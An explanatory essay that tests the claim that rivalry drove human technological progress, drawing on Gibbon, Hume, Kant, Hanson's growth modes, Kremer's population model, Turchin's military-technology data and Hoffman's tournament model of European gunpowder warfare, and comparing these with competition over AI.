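# Competition as a Driver of Human Technological Progress, and the Comparison with a Race Involving Advanced AI

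## What the claim says, and the kinds of competition it covers

Historians and economists have long credited competition with much of human technological progress. States that fear their neighbours improve their weapons and try to attract inventors, and firms that fear losing customers look for cheaper ways of making things. Companies and governments now compete to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some people expect this rivalry to drive progress as earlier ones did, only faster. Others apply the idea to AI systems themselves, which might one day compete with humans for work, resources or power. Whether history supports either expectation depends a good deal on which rivalries one considers.

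### Gibbon, Hume and Kant

The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, Edward Gibbon asked whether modern Europe could suffer the same calamity as Rome. (His memoirs date the writing before 1774; Ghosh (2012), in *Gibbon Observed*, examines a newer view that dates it to early 1780.) He thought Europe was fairly safe, partly because it was divided into twelve kingdoms, three commonwealths and various smaller states. In peace, knowledge and industry were "accelerated by the emulation of so many active rivals". In war, these rivals fought "temperate and undecisive contests", which exercised their armies without destroying any of the states. He thought Rome had achieved its unity through the loss of freedom and military spirit.

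In the same essay, Gibbon gave an early description of acceleration, writing that human progress was "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". Later writers linked this acceleration to rivalry, but Gibbon did not explain humanity's long progress that way. He put more weight on the durability of ordinary skills. He argued that any village can keep up fire, metalworking and the growing of grain without a genius or a government, so the useful arts survive disasters, and that war, commerce and religious zeal spread them abroad.

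In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), David Hume argued that nothing favoured learning more than a number of neighbouring, independent states with commerce between them. He called emulation an obvious source of improvement, but what he "would chiefly insist on" was the check that small territories place on power and authority. A doctrine that is widely accepted in one country meets critics in the next. Hume noted that the French embraced Descartes's philosophy while other nations found its weaknesses, and that Newton's theory received its severest examination from foreigners. He thought China's sciences advanced slowly partly because the whole country shared one language, one law and the authority of Confucius, and nobody had the courage to object.

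This mechanism differs from the pressure to try harder when a rival is close behind, because scholars gain room to disagree even if no ruler is racing another. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), the economic historian Joel Mokyr traces the idea through all three writers and bases his own account of Europe mainly on Hume's version.

Immanuel Kant gave a bold form of the trying-harder version in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He argued that without mutual opposition, human talents would have stayed undeveloped in a contented shepherd's life. He compared people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each must reach past the others for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. He also thought that states could not neglect their culture without losing power to other states. But he made the benefits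 of opposition conditional on a society whose laws fix the limits of everyone's freedom. He saw no such law between states, and thought that war, armaments and the constant readiness for war there "stunt the full development of human nature". Quoting him only in favour of rivalry between states therefore leaves out that he also thought it wasteful.

### The argument in four steps

Put as a chain of premises, the modern argument runs:

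1. Technological progress sped up over the course of history.
2. Rivalry was a main cause of the speeding up.
3. Rivalry over AI, or between humans and AI, is of the same kind.
4. So we should expect fast progress, costs from haste, and losses for those who fall behind.

Premise 1 can be tested by measurement. It would be false if growth had been at a steady rate, or if the apparent acceleration came from the way scholars fill gaps in the data. If the acceleration was real but has since stopped, the premise would still be true of the past but would be a poor guide to the future.

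Premise 2 is harder to test because rivalry is nearly everywhere, and a constant cause cannot by itself explain a change. Long stretches of fierce rivalry with little invention would count against it, as would steady invention where nobody had a serious rival. In a later column for VoxEU, Mokyr concedes that the Indian subcontinent and the Middle East were divided into many states for much of their history, and Africa even more so, without a comparable take-off. So rivalry among states was not enough, though it may still have been necessary. A competing explanation that fits the record equally well would also weaken the premise, and the economist Michael Kremer offered one in which larger populations produce more ideas.

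Premise 3 fails if the conditions under which rivalry once helped are missing now. Gibbon's account of Europe suggests that rivalry helps when several rivals have roughly comparable strength, can copy one another, and can survive losing. If one party can permanently win the AI race, or if the losers cannot recover, the older cases are much weaker evidence for what an AI race would do.

The conclusion combines three predictions, and one could fail while the others hold. Progress might be no faster if rivals spend their effort blocking each other, or if a shortage limits its pace. Harm from haste might stay small if those who hurry also pay for the accidents. Falling behind might not cause losses either. In *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, Hume denied that a nation ordinarily suffers from its neighbours' prosperity. He claimed that every improvement Britain had made in two centuries came from imitating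 foreigners, and that richer neighbours bought more British goods. On that view, a trading nation that has fallen behind has more to copy and better customers, so the prediction of losses requires some feature that ordinary trade lacks.

### The record behind the first premise

Technology has no natural unit, so people who study growth over very long periods usually measure population or world output (the value of all goods and services produced) instead. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fitted curves to world output over two million years. He treated history as a few "modes", each growing at its own constant rate and overtaking the one before. The figures below, from his May 2000 revision, give the time that output takes to double in each mode.

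| Mode | Simple sum of modes | Version with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple sum adds the modes together, and it needed an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to bridge farming and industry. The other version combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which equals the simple sum when a = 1. A large a gives a sudden switch between modes, and an a close to zero gives a very slow one. Hanson's best fit for a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming. In the abstract of his December revision, Hanson (2000) described each mode as growing a hundred times faster than its predecessor.

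The gap between the foraging and farming growth rates is so wide that large errors would not close it, but the figures are much less precise than they look. Hanson had 54 data points. For the time before 10,000 BC he used only two population figures, inferred largely from genetic evidence: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That rise amounts to 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one about every 220,000 years, which is very nearly the foraging rate in the table. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". Even the later figures are indirect. The economic historian Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated early output from population by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. For most of the period, the output figures therefore reflect technology only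 to the extent that better techniques supported more people.

The industrial figure has a different weakness, which is that nobody has observed a world economy that doubles every 6.3 years. Hanson's curve was heading towards that rate, in a transition that would not pass its midpoint until 2020. Doublings have instead become slower since 1975. According to the essay *Hyperbolic growth*, the first doubling of output after the year 0 took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the next had already taken longer than 20 when the essay appeared. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise puts growth over the last half-century well below the long-run trend. These sources all rely on De Long's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Open Philanthropy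 points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can be sure whether this one will.

There is also a dispute about whether growth sped up in a few steps or smoothly as the economy got bigger. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had modelled smooth acceleration with the equation g = s·y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady; if B is above zero, growth accelerates. The commenter estimated B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. But the economy of 1820 was surprisingly large compared with what the model predicted from data up to 1700, and the commenter allowed that the acceleration may have come in episodes after all. The commenter also complained that almost nobody in this literature, Hanson included, says exactly how to measure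 a good fit, and doubted whether elaborate mathematics is worthwhile with data this bad.

Whether growth rose in steps or accelerated smoothly matters for premise 2. In Hanson's account, the farming economy grew at one rate from about 4900 BC until the modern era, a period when many kingdoms were at war. If the rate held steady throughout those wars, rivalry between kingdoms alone cannot explain why it later changed. A smooth acceleration fits the claim better, since rivalry could have intensified as people grew more numerous and lived closer together. The data do not settle which account is right, but they do support the conclusion that growth was far faster in the industrial era than in the farming era, and far faster in the farming era than before it.

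### What counts as competition

Competition, or rivalry, is a situation in which one party's gain of something scarce reduces what others can get. For example, a customer who buys a loaf from one baker will not buy it from another on the same street, so each baker has a reason to bake better bread or charge less. But neither wins outright, since both shops open again the next morning and the second-best baker still makes a living.

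A race is competition for a prize that goes wholly or mostly to whoever finishes first. Two inventors who seek the same patent are in a race. The one who files a week later may get nothing for equally good work, which gives both a stronger reason to hurry than to check their results.

In an arms race, rivals repeatedly build up capabilities in response to one another, as when two navies each build ships because the other has done so. It can go on for decades and leave both sides poorer and no safer. Gibbon noted the complaint that the preparations for a siege would found and maintain a flourishing colony. An arms race has a finish line only if some level of strength would end the contest for good, though naval planners may talk of "winning" regardless.

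In a tournament, each party's chance of winning a prize rises with its share of the total effort. Suppose two firms bid for one contract and spend x and y on their proposals. In the simplest model, the first firm wins with probability x/(x + y). If it spends three times as much as the other, it has a 75% chance of winning. If both firms then double their spending, its chance is still 75%, though the buyer may get a better design. By contrast, if two inventors working on the same invention both double their effort, the invention will probably arrive sooner.

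Emulation, the word Gibbon and Hume used, is the effort to equal or outdo someone whose success one can see. It does not require competing for anything scarce. A baker may copy a recipe from a town too far away to share any customers, and the British manufacturers Hume described learned their trades from foreigners who continued to prosper. People confuse emulation with competition because the two often occur together, but people can benefit from having something to copy even when they face no threat of losing.

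In selection between groups, practices spread because the groups that have them grow, conquer others or are copied. If villages with a better plough feed more children and settle more land, the plough spreads even though no villager was trying to compete. This kind of competition acts on whole populations, often over generations, and favours whatever helps a group expand, whether or not it is pleasant.

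A hegemon is a state so much stronger than its neighbours that none can seriously contest it. Gibbon's Rome is the standard example. Hume wrote that China let its army decay because it had no neighbours to fear except the Tartars. But bakers, generals and scholars within a hegemon still compete with one another, so evidence that a hegemon invented little would be evidence about rivalry between states, not about rivalry in general.

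None of these definitions guarantees that the effort is useful. Mokyr distinguishes work that adds to a society's wealth from work that moves wealth from one owner to another. He puts designing new military technologies in the second category, along with lobbying and price-fixing. He also warns against treating states as if they were firms, because firms normally compete under peaceful rules, whereas rivalry between European states often led to wars that could destroy whatever the rivalry had gained.

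### Three comparisons with AI

AI developers, also called frontier labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train frontier models, which are among the most capable AI systems of their time. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusts the program's billions of numerical settings until it performs well. This takes a lot of specialised chips and money.

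Competition between AI developers most closely resembles competition between rival firms. Developers sell to some of the same customers and hire from the same pool of researchers, and a company in second place can still earn revenue, much like the two bakers. This competition becomes a race only if being first brings a prize that latecomers cannot share. People who call AI development a race often assume such a prize without saying what it is.

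Competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, has precedents in military history. Each government stands to lose power and security, and the danger Mokyr describes, that the rivalry turns violent, applies to states in a way it does not to companies. Competition between states also overlaps with competition between companies, since developers depend on the chips, electricity and permissions that governments control.

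The comparison between humans and AI differs from the other two, in which humans run both sides and AI is what they compete to build. Here the AI systems would themselves be competitors, which presupposes that they pursue something scarce that humans also want, or at least that they displace humans as if they did. It is also not obvious that falling behind would spur anyone on. Hume expected manufacturers to keep finding work "while they remain on an equal footing" with their neighbours, but he thought that importing art of too high a standard could destroy emulation. He believed that the many Italian paintings brought into England had discouraged English painters. He was generally optimistic about trade but made an exception for the Dutch, who worked as brokers and carriers for other nations and had reason to fear the day when those nations managed their own affairs, though he thought that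 day was far off. People who earn their living by doing work for others that a machine may soon do instead are in something like the Dutch position, and evidence from evenly matched rivals is of little use in predicting how they will fare.

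## Population, shared knowledge and rivalry between groups as causes of acceleration

Technology could have sped up without rivalry. If more people have more ideas, and better techniques feed more people, each advance adds to the number of inventors who might make the next one. This explanation is the strongest alternative to premise 2, the claim that rivalry was a main cause of the acceleration. It also has an equation that can be compared with the historical record.

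### Kremer's model

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) starts from a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, which has nothing to do with competition between rivals. Any number of farmers can use the same plough design, whereas a loaf feeds only the person who eats it. Inventing the plough also takes no more work for a million users than for a hundred. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

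Write N for population, T for the level of technology and k for the inventiveness of the average person. Then

dT/dt = kNT

The equation includes population, N, because more people make more inventions, and the level of technology, T, because a larger stock of techniques gives them more to build on. Dividing both sides by T gives a growth rate of kN, so doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves.

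The other half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until it presses against the food supply. Let output be T·N^α, with α between 0 and 1, because the amount of land does not change and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then T·N^(α−1). Whenever this rises above the level ȳ at which births just balance deaths, population grows until output per person has fallen back to ȳ. Hence

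N = (T/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

and population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people. Putting the two halves together,

growth rate of N = kN/(1−α)

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. Under ordinary exponential growth, by contrast, the percentage stays the same however many people there are.

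Kremer fitted this relationship to 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, and found that each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.524 percentage points higher. A world of one billion should therefore grow at 0.52% a year and a world of two billion at 1.05%. Because growth speeds up as population rises, the equation implies 95 years to get from one billion to two, and 48 years from two to four. The actual times, interpolated from Kremer's population series, were roughly 112 and 44 years, which is fairly close. The next doubling, from four billion to eight, should have taken 24 years but took about 48.

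Taken literally, the equation makes population infinite at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated a similar curve to Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumes was a joke. Kremer's fuller version avoids this result. Population cannot grow at unlimited speed, so technology eventually outpaces it, incomes rise, and richer families have fewer children. He also considers the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that the same number of people may find it harder to raise technology by 1% when it is already advanced. In an extreme case, where each invention adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate rises roughly with N^(2/3) instead of N. Growth still accelerates because the exponent is above zero.

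Rivalry could still enter the model by raising k, the inventiveness of the average person. Frightened rulers or ambitious merchants might have this effect, and Kremer accepts that institutions may explain most of the differences between countries, or between one century and the next. But if rivalry merely kept k high, the same history would have happened sooner, and the acceleration would still have come from the growth of the population, N. War also reduces N. In Kremer's data, the Mongol conquests cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million in a century, and such disasters interrupt the trend.

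Scarcity, rather than competition from rivals, might have driven people to invent. The economist Ester Boserup held that people adopt new techniques when their population grows too large for the old techniques to feed. Kremer objects that incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. If hardship drove invention, it should have slowed as incomes rose.

### Four regions cut off by the sea

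World population totals provide only one history for testing the model, so Kremer also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which lost nearly all contact with one another when rising seas flooded land bridges at the end of the last ice age. If all four began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster. The last column below gives the population density the model implies for 1500, with k chosen to match the Old World.

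| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Ranking regions by their level of technology in 1500 gives the same order as ranking them by land area. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Kremer puts the probability of this match arising by chance at 1 in 24. On Flinders Island, a smaller island near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

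The comparison covers only four regions, and they differed in more than size. The Americas had over six times the density that the model implies, which Kremer attributes partly to errors in the early figures and partly to differences in land or in the date of separation. A worse difficulty for the question of rivalry is that a larger region has both more people and more separate societies that can threaten one another. The Old World had the most inventors and very probably the most wars between organised states. The comparison is good evidence against the view that technology grows at its own pace regardless of population, but it cannot separate the effect of population from the effect of having many neighbouring societies.

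Tasmania is also a disputed case. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained the loss of tools there with a model in which learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies are worse than the original, a few are better, and a small population has too few learners to produce enough lucky improvements. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* (2012) lists objections, including small populations that maintained highly complex technologies. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites an archaeological review that concluded Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on making more complex things such as canoes and clothes.

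Evidence from other small societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts across 40 small food-producing groups. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) notes that the relationship may be stronger among such groups than among hunter-gatherers. In the 2019 experiment, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over successive generations only among those who saw a single predecessor's work, perhaps because more examples overloaded people's memory. An experiment this small is weak evidence about a civilisation with writing and specialists, but it shows that more inventors need not mean faster progress if nobody can absorb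 what they have made.

### How far to trust the early figures

Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) calls their pre-1500 figures for most countries little more than guesses. For example, McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had almost no data on Germany before the late Middle Ages, but still gave totals for it. They preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it fit an exponential curve better.

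A modest change to that total can remove the acceleration. The series gives a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth clearly accelerated, from about 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth no longer accelerates. One of the replies to *Does economic history point toward a singularity* argues that errors of a factor of 1.5 can have this effect, and that the real errors could easily be larger. The post itself traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

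Kremer anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he was looking for, since an underestimate of population in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast. Smoothing the figures along an exponential curve would also hide it by making growth look constant. These are fair replies to the charge of noise, but they do not answer another of Guinnane's complaints, that McEvedy and Jones often guessed a population from the number of people they thought an economy could support. To that extent, they assumed a link between technology and population when producing the data later used to test it.

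Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, report a lack of evidence that population and technology drove each other upwards in foraging societies, where the ecosystem tightly limited population size. Kremer's feedback loop may therefore have started only with farming. It remains the best simple explanation of why growth could accelerate without a change in human nature or politics, but the figures cannot show that it drove growth throughout the million years they cover.

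### Military technology in 35 regions

Rivalry should matter most for weapons. Weapons also leave better traces than most technologies, because people fought often and built walls. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used the Seshat databank, a large collection of coded historical and archaeological data, to follow 373 polities in 35 regions from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. A polity is any independent political unit, from a village to an empire, and each region is roughly 100 by 100 kilometres. For each century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies a polity used. They grouped the technologies into metals, projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications, and combined the groups into one score.

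They then asked which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next. They used world population as a measure of potential inventors, following the same equation, dT/dt = kNT. They measured connection to other centres by how close each region was to the Silk Routes, the overland trade network across Eurasia. They also recorded whether a region had iron and mounted warfare, how much its farms yielded, and how closely its language was related to those of other regions. Two more measures described the polity itself, one covering its size and levels of hierarchy and the other its government, infrastructure, writing and money.

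The best predictor by far was the region's own score a century earlier. The other conditions had the following standardised coefficients, which give the change in the score, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in the predictor.

| Condition a century earlier | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry combined | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Related languages | 0.037 |
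| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm yields | 0.020 |

The result for farm yields did not hold up in every check. A polity's size and administration had no consistent effect. This surprised Turchin and colleagues, who had expected larger and better-run states to have more resources for developing or adopting weapons.

The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the scores (an R² of 0.96), largely because a region's armoury changes slowly, so its score in one century is a good predictor of its score in the next. Without the terms for past scores and related languages, the model still accounted for 72%. The military score includes iron and horses, which could have made their effect circular, but Turchin and colleagues obtained essentially the same results after removing metals and animals from the score.

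World population is a weaker test of Kremer's theory than it looks, because it has a single value per century for all 35 regions and so cannot explain why Mesopotamia was ahead of Hawaii. Its effect is also hard to distinguish from that of anything else that rose worldwide over the same millennia. Turchin and colleagues accept that another variable correlated with population might predict the scores better.

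The study did not measure rivalry, so its findings on this point are harder to interpret. It interprets the strong effect of iron and cavalry as a sign of arms races, in which mounted archers from the steppe threatened farming societies, which responded with better armour and walls and with horsemen of their own. This is plausible, and it fits the general pattern in which chain mail and plate armour followed stronger bows and crossbows. But a society that copies cavalry out of fear will receive the same score as one that copies it because a trader has shown how useful horses are. The score also doesn't show whether anyone in the region invented a weapon or merely adopted it.

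Closeness to the Silk Routes is ambiguous in the same way, because the routes carried knowledge of weapons and also ran through the lands of the people most likely to use them. Turchin and colleagues give the example of Arabia, which adopted much of the Eurasian military package around AD 300 as trade drew it towards the Persian and Roman empires. These empires were dangerous neighbours that could also supply the designs. To separate the two influences, researchers would want to know where each weapon was invented, and to compare regions that traded widely but faced little threat with regions that faced great threats but traded little. Turchin and colleagues leave direct measures of conflict, and the separation of invention from adoption, to later work. The economic historian Philip Hoffman has modelled the pressure of war directly, but only for European gunpowder weapons.

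As it stands, the study supports the view that military technology depended more on a wide network of societies than on the qualities of any one state. Its findings are consistent with rivalry being a major cause, or one of several reasons societies copied what others already had.

### Selection between groups

Rivalry can also shape technology through selection between groups, which does not require anyone to invent in response to a threat. The spread of farming is an example. According to Lenton and Scheffer, people took up farming independently at least six to ten times, although early farmers often got fewer calories for their work than foragers did. But farming fed more people on the same land, so dense farming populations tended to spread at the expense of foragers. Once a population outgrew what foraging on the surrounding land could feed, it could not easily go back to foraging.

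Peter Turchin, in *Ultrasociety* (2016), applies this reasoning to war. Groups that could get more people to cooperate won more often, and their institutions spread with them. Over thousands of years, this produced large states whose members mostly live in peace with one another. Henrich makes a similar case for competition between groups in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), but he explains technology mainly by how many minds a society has and how well they are connected. If war built larger peaceful societies, it may have sped up invention by bringing more people into contact, and rivalry would then be an indirect cause of the growth in Kremer's N. The military data offer little support for this, however, since the size of a polity did not predict its later technology. Ideas evidently crossed borders well enough for a small state to draw on inventors outside it.

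Selection through the extinction of whole societies is also far too slow to explain the Industrial Revolution. Lenton and Scheffer put its timescale at about 500 years, which might suit the early history of states. Selection works faster when successful systems spread by growing or being copied, but this process depends less on conflict, because a practice can be copied without its original users defeating anyone.

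Robin Hanson's *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) uses the argument to warn about the present. He argues that selection used to keep norms workable because there were many fairly separate cultures, and those with bad norms shrank or fell to their neighbours. Most have since merged into a few very large ones, and peace and wealth let a culture keep harmful norms for a long time without collapsing. Norms still change quickly, but selection now removes few of the bad changes. One of his main examples is the fall of birth rates below the level needed to replace the population.

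"Harmful" here means harmful to a culture's long-run survival, and a norm of small families may still suit the people who follow it very well. Kremer's model also explains falling births without any failure of selection, because higher incomes make time more valuable and education more common. Hanson's claim is difficult to test, because a world with only a few large cultures offers few cases to compare. If he is right, Kremer's equation implies that technological progress would slow as the population shrank, unless people became more inventive or AI systems added to the number of researchers.

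### An arms race in the human brain

Some biologists place the decisive rivalry much earlier, in the evolution of the human brain, which has roughly tripled in size since the australopithecines, ape-like relatives of early humans. Richard Alexander proposed that once early humans could control predators and food supplies well enough, the main threat to them was other humans. In his account, people competed in coalitions, and each improvement in the ability to plan, cooperate or deceive raised the standard for everyone else. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this into a full account in *Ecological Dominance, Social Competition, and Coalitionary Arms Races* (2005). The hypothesis explains why brains might keep growing even after people had solved the problems of their physical environment. But a correlation between large brains and complex social lives does not show which came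 first.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to get around this in *Inference of Ecological and Social Drivers of Human Brain-Size Evolution* (2018). A brain uses a great deal of energy, so its owner's skills must bring in enough energy to support it. They built a model of this trade-off and varied the kinds of challenge people faced: alone against nature, together against nature, against another individual, or as a group against another group. In the model, brains and bodies of modern human size evolved when 60% of the challenges were alone against nature, 30% were together against nature and 10% were between groups. Competition between individuals appeared unimportant. They concluded that ecological challenges drove the expansion of the brain, and that culture perhaps strongly promoted it.

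The percentages describe the mix of challenges that best reproduced human brains and bodies in the model, so they do not mean that fighting between groups produced a tenth of the brain. They also depend on assumptions about how brain tissue turns into skill and skill into food, for which there is no direct record. Even so, this is a serious attempt to test causes instead of correlations, and the arms race between groups plays only a minor part in the result. War between groups may have mattered more for traits outside the model, such as loyalty to one's own side.

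## War between rulers and the improvement of gunpowder weapons

The effects of rivalry can be tested more closely with gunpowder weapons than with brains or ancient armour, because buyers left records of what they paid for guns and historians know when rulers fought. The Chinese invented gunpowder, and the Japanese, Ottomans and Indians used it with skill, but by the 1700s western Europeans were making and using better cannons, muskets, fortresses and warships than anyone else. By 1800 they had conquered about 35% of the globe. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Philip Hoffman (2012) argues that the usual explanation, competition between European states, is not enough.

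The historian Paul Kennedy gave a well-known version of that answer, in which military rivalry set off an arms race, while competitive markets encouraged military innovation and kept any one country from building an empire. Hoffman objects that early modern European farmers also sold in highly competitive markets, yet their productivity hardly grew. His main counterexample is eighteenth-century India, which should have been a leader in military innovation if war and markets were enough. As the Mughal Empire fell apart, its successor states fought almost constantly with gunpowder weapons, and they had an active market for arms and soldiers. Their commanders quickly adopted new weapons and tactics, but most of these came from western Europe through imports, mercenary officers and renegade experts.

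Hoffman therefore needed to explain why war sometimes improves weapons and sometimes does not. He began with why rulers chose to fight. The major European powers spent 40 to 80% of their budgets directly on the military. Kings gained glory from victory, while their subjects bore most of the cost. Outside civil wars, no major monarch lost his throne through defeat in battle between 1500 and 1790. Rulers also found it hard to settle their quarrels by bargaining, because they could not divide glory or win it without fighting. But Hoffman accepts that rulers elsewhere in Eurasia could be just as obsessed with glory, so these motives explain why Europeans fought so often but not why their weapons improved faster.

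### The tournament model

In Hoffman's model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P, such as territory, a trading advantage or glory. A ruler who chooses to fight pays a fixed cost b to set up an army or navy and a tax system. He then decides how many resources, z, to raise for the war, at a political cost of c per unit. This cost includes resistance to conscription and higher taxes, and opposition from elites who want to keep tax revenue for themselves. Ruler 1's cost per unit is no higher than ruler 2's, so c1 ≤ c2.

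As with the two firms bidding for a contract, each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. Ruler 1 can therefore expect to gain

P·z1/(z1 + z2) − c1·z1 − b

Each ruler raises his spending until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. If Z is the two rulers' combined spending, ruler 1 stops where P·z2/Z² = c1 and ruler 2 stops where P·z1/Z² = c2. Adding the two equations gives P/Z = c1 + c2, and therefore

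Z = P/(c1 + c2)

Ruler 2, who has the higher costs, then wins with probability c1/(c1 + c2). After paying for everything, he can expect P·[c1/(c1 + c2)]² − b. He will fight only if this is at least zero, which means that war requires

P ≥ b(1 + c2/c1)²

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and c1 is 1. The table shows what happens as ruler 2's costs rise.

| c2 | Smallest prize that leads to war | Outcome | Total spending Z | Ruler 2's chance of winning |
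|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | War | 50 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 90 | War | about 33 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 160 | Ruler 2 stays out | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, ruler 2 would lose 3.75 on average by fighting, so he stays at home. Ruler 1 pays his fixed cost of 10, takes the prize unopposed and spends nothing more. Total spending beyond the fixed costs falls gradually to about 32 as c2 rises to 2.16, then drops abruptly to zero. A moderately unequal contest can therefore produce nearly as much military effort as an equal one, but a slightly more unequal one produces none.

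Rulers can also fight without spending much. If both have a political cost of 4, they are still evenly matched and fight, but their total spending, Z, is only 12.5. If the prize is also worth only 50, they still fight, and Z falls to 6.25. Whether rulers fight depends on the size of the prize relative to the fixed cost and on how similar their political costs are, while the amount they spend depends on the size of the prize relative to the sum of their political costs.

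### From spending to better weapons

Hoffman assumes that military technology improved mainly through learning by doing, as rulers fought, noticed what worked and used it again. For instance, French and English commanders who had fought the Spanish infantry in the sixteenth century urged their own countries to copy its training and discipline. In Hoffman's model, each unit of spending buys one random draw from a range of possible innovations, and the best draw becomes the new state of the art.

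The claim that big spenders learn much more depends on good ideas being fairly rare, which is plausible, but Hoffman does not measure how rare they are. For illustration, suppose an innovation can be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the chance that a single draw is worth less than x is x^(1/50). Most draws are then almost worthless, and only about one in 73 is worth more than 0.5. On average, the best of 50 draws is worth 0.5, the best of 33 is worth 0.4, and the best of 6.25 (treating Z as a continuous quantity) is worth 0.11. If good ideas were common, six draws would do nearly as well as fifty.

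Other rulers copy the best innovation before the next reign, so no ruler starts the next contest with a technological lead. Hoffman compares this to an idealised prize system that puts winning ideas in the public domain. If the limits of knowledge stay fixed, progress eventually slows. In the illustration, ten reigns with 50 draws each bring the technology to about 0.91, and ten more add only 0.04. Hoffman uses this to explain why constant use did little to improve old weapons such as mounted archery, which dated from about 800 BC. Gunpowder was new enough to have much more room for improvement. If each advance also extends the limits of knowledge, progress need not slow, but it still stops when rulers stop fighting.

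Hoffman writes that the model's insights stay the same with more than two rulers, because what matters is that two are willing to fight instead of one. The model therefore differs from the usual idea that more competitors are better. Its results would also hold if rulers did deliberate research, as long as the research depended on the same spending, because the ruler most likely to win the war would also be most likely to find the best innovation.

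The model also leaves out a good deal. In it, a ruler chooses only once, at the start of his reign, whether to be warlike or peaceful, and alliances count only as another way to raise resources. A bigger problem is that nobody can observe political costs directly, so Hoffman infers them from tax revolts, opposition by elites and low wartime taxes. But taxes could also be low because the prize was small or the enemy was weak, so low taxes are not independent proof that a ruler's political costs were high.

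### Four conditions for progress

For the gunpowder technology to keep improving, the model requires four conditions to hold together:

1. Rulers keep going to war, generation after generation.
2. They spend heavily on it.
3. They rely mainly on gunpowder weapons.
4. They can get other people's latest advances cheaply.

Hoffman finds that only western Europe met all four conditions throughout the early modern period. Insight Turkey's review of his later book quotes him as dating this from 1400 on. France was at war with foreign enemies for 52% of the years from 1500 to 1799, England (later Great Britain) for 53% and Spain for 81%, and none of these wars was against nomads. By the eighteenth century France spent 5 to 10% of its national income on the military and Britain perhaps as much as 28%, compared with about 5% for the United States at the end of the Cold War. Advances also spread easily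 between neighbours, through espionage and a long-standing market for weapons and military skills.

China was at war for 56% of the same three centuries, slightly more than France. Excluding wars against nomads, the figure is 3%. The nomads had no cities to besiege and could ride off into the steppe, where an infantry army could not carry enough food to follow them. Soldiers could not easily fire muskets from horseback, so mounted archers remained the better choice. China was therefore often at war but got little practice with guns. As the Ming dynasty collapsed in the seventeenth century, however, its troops fought the Manchus and rebels with muskets and artillery, and an arms race began. Once the Qing dynasty unified the country, nomads were again the main enemy.

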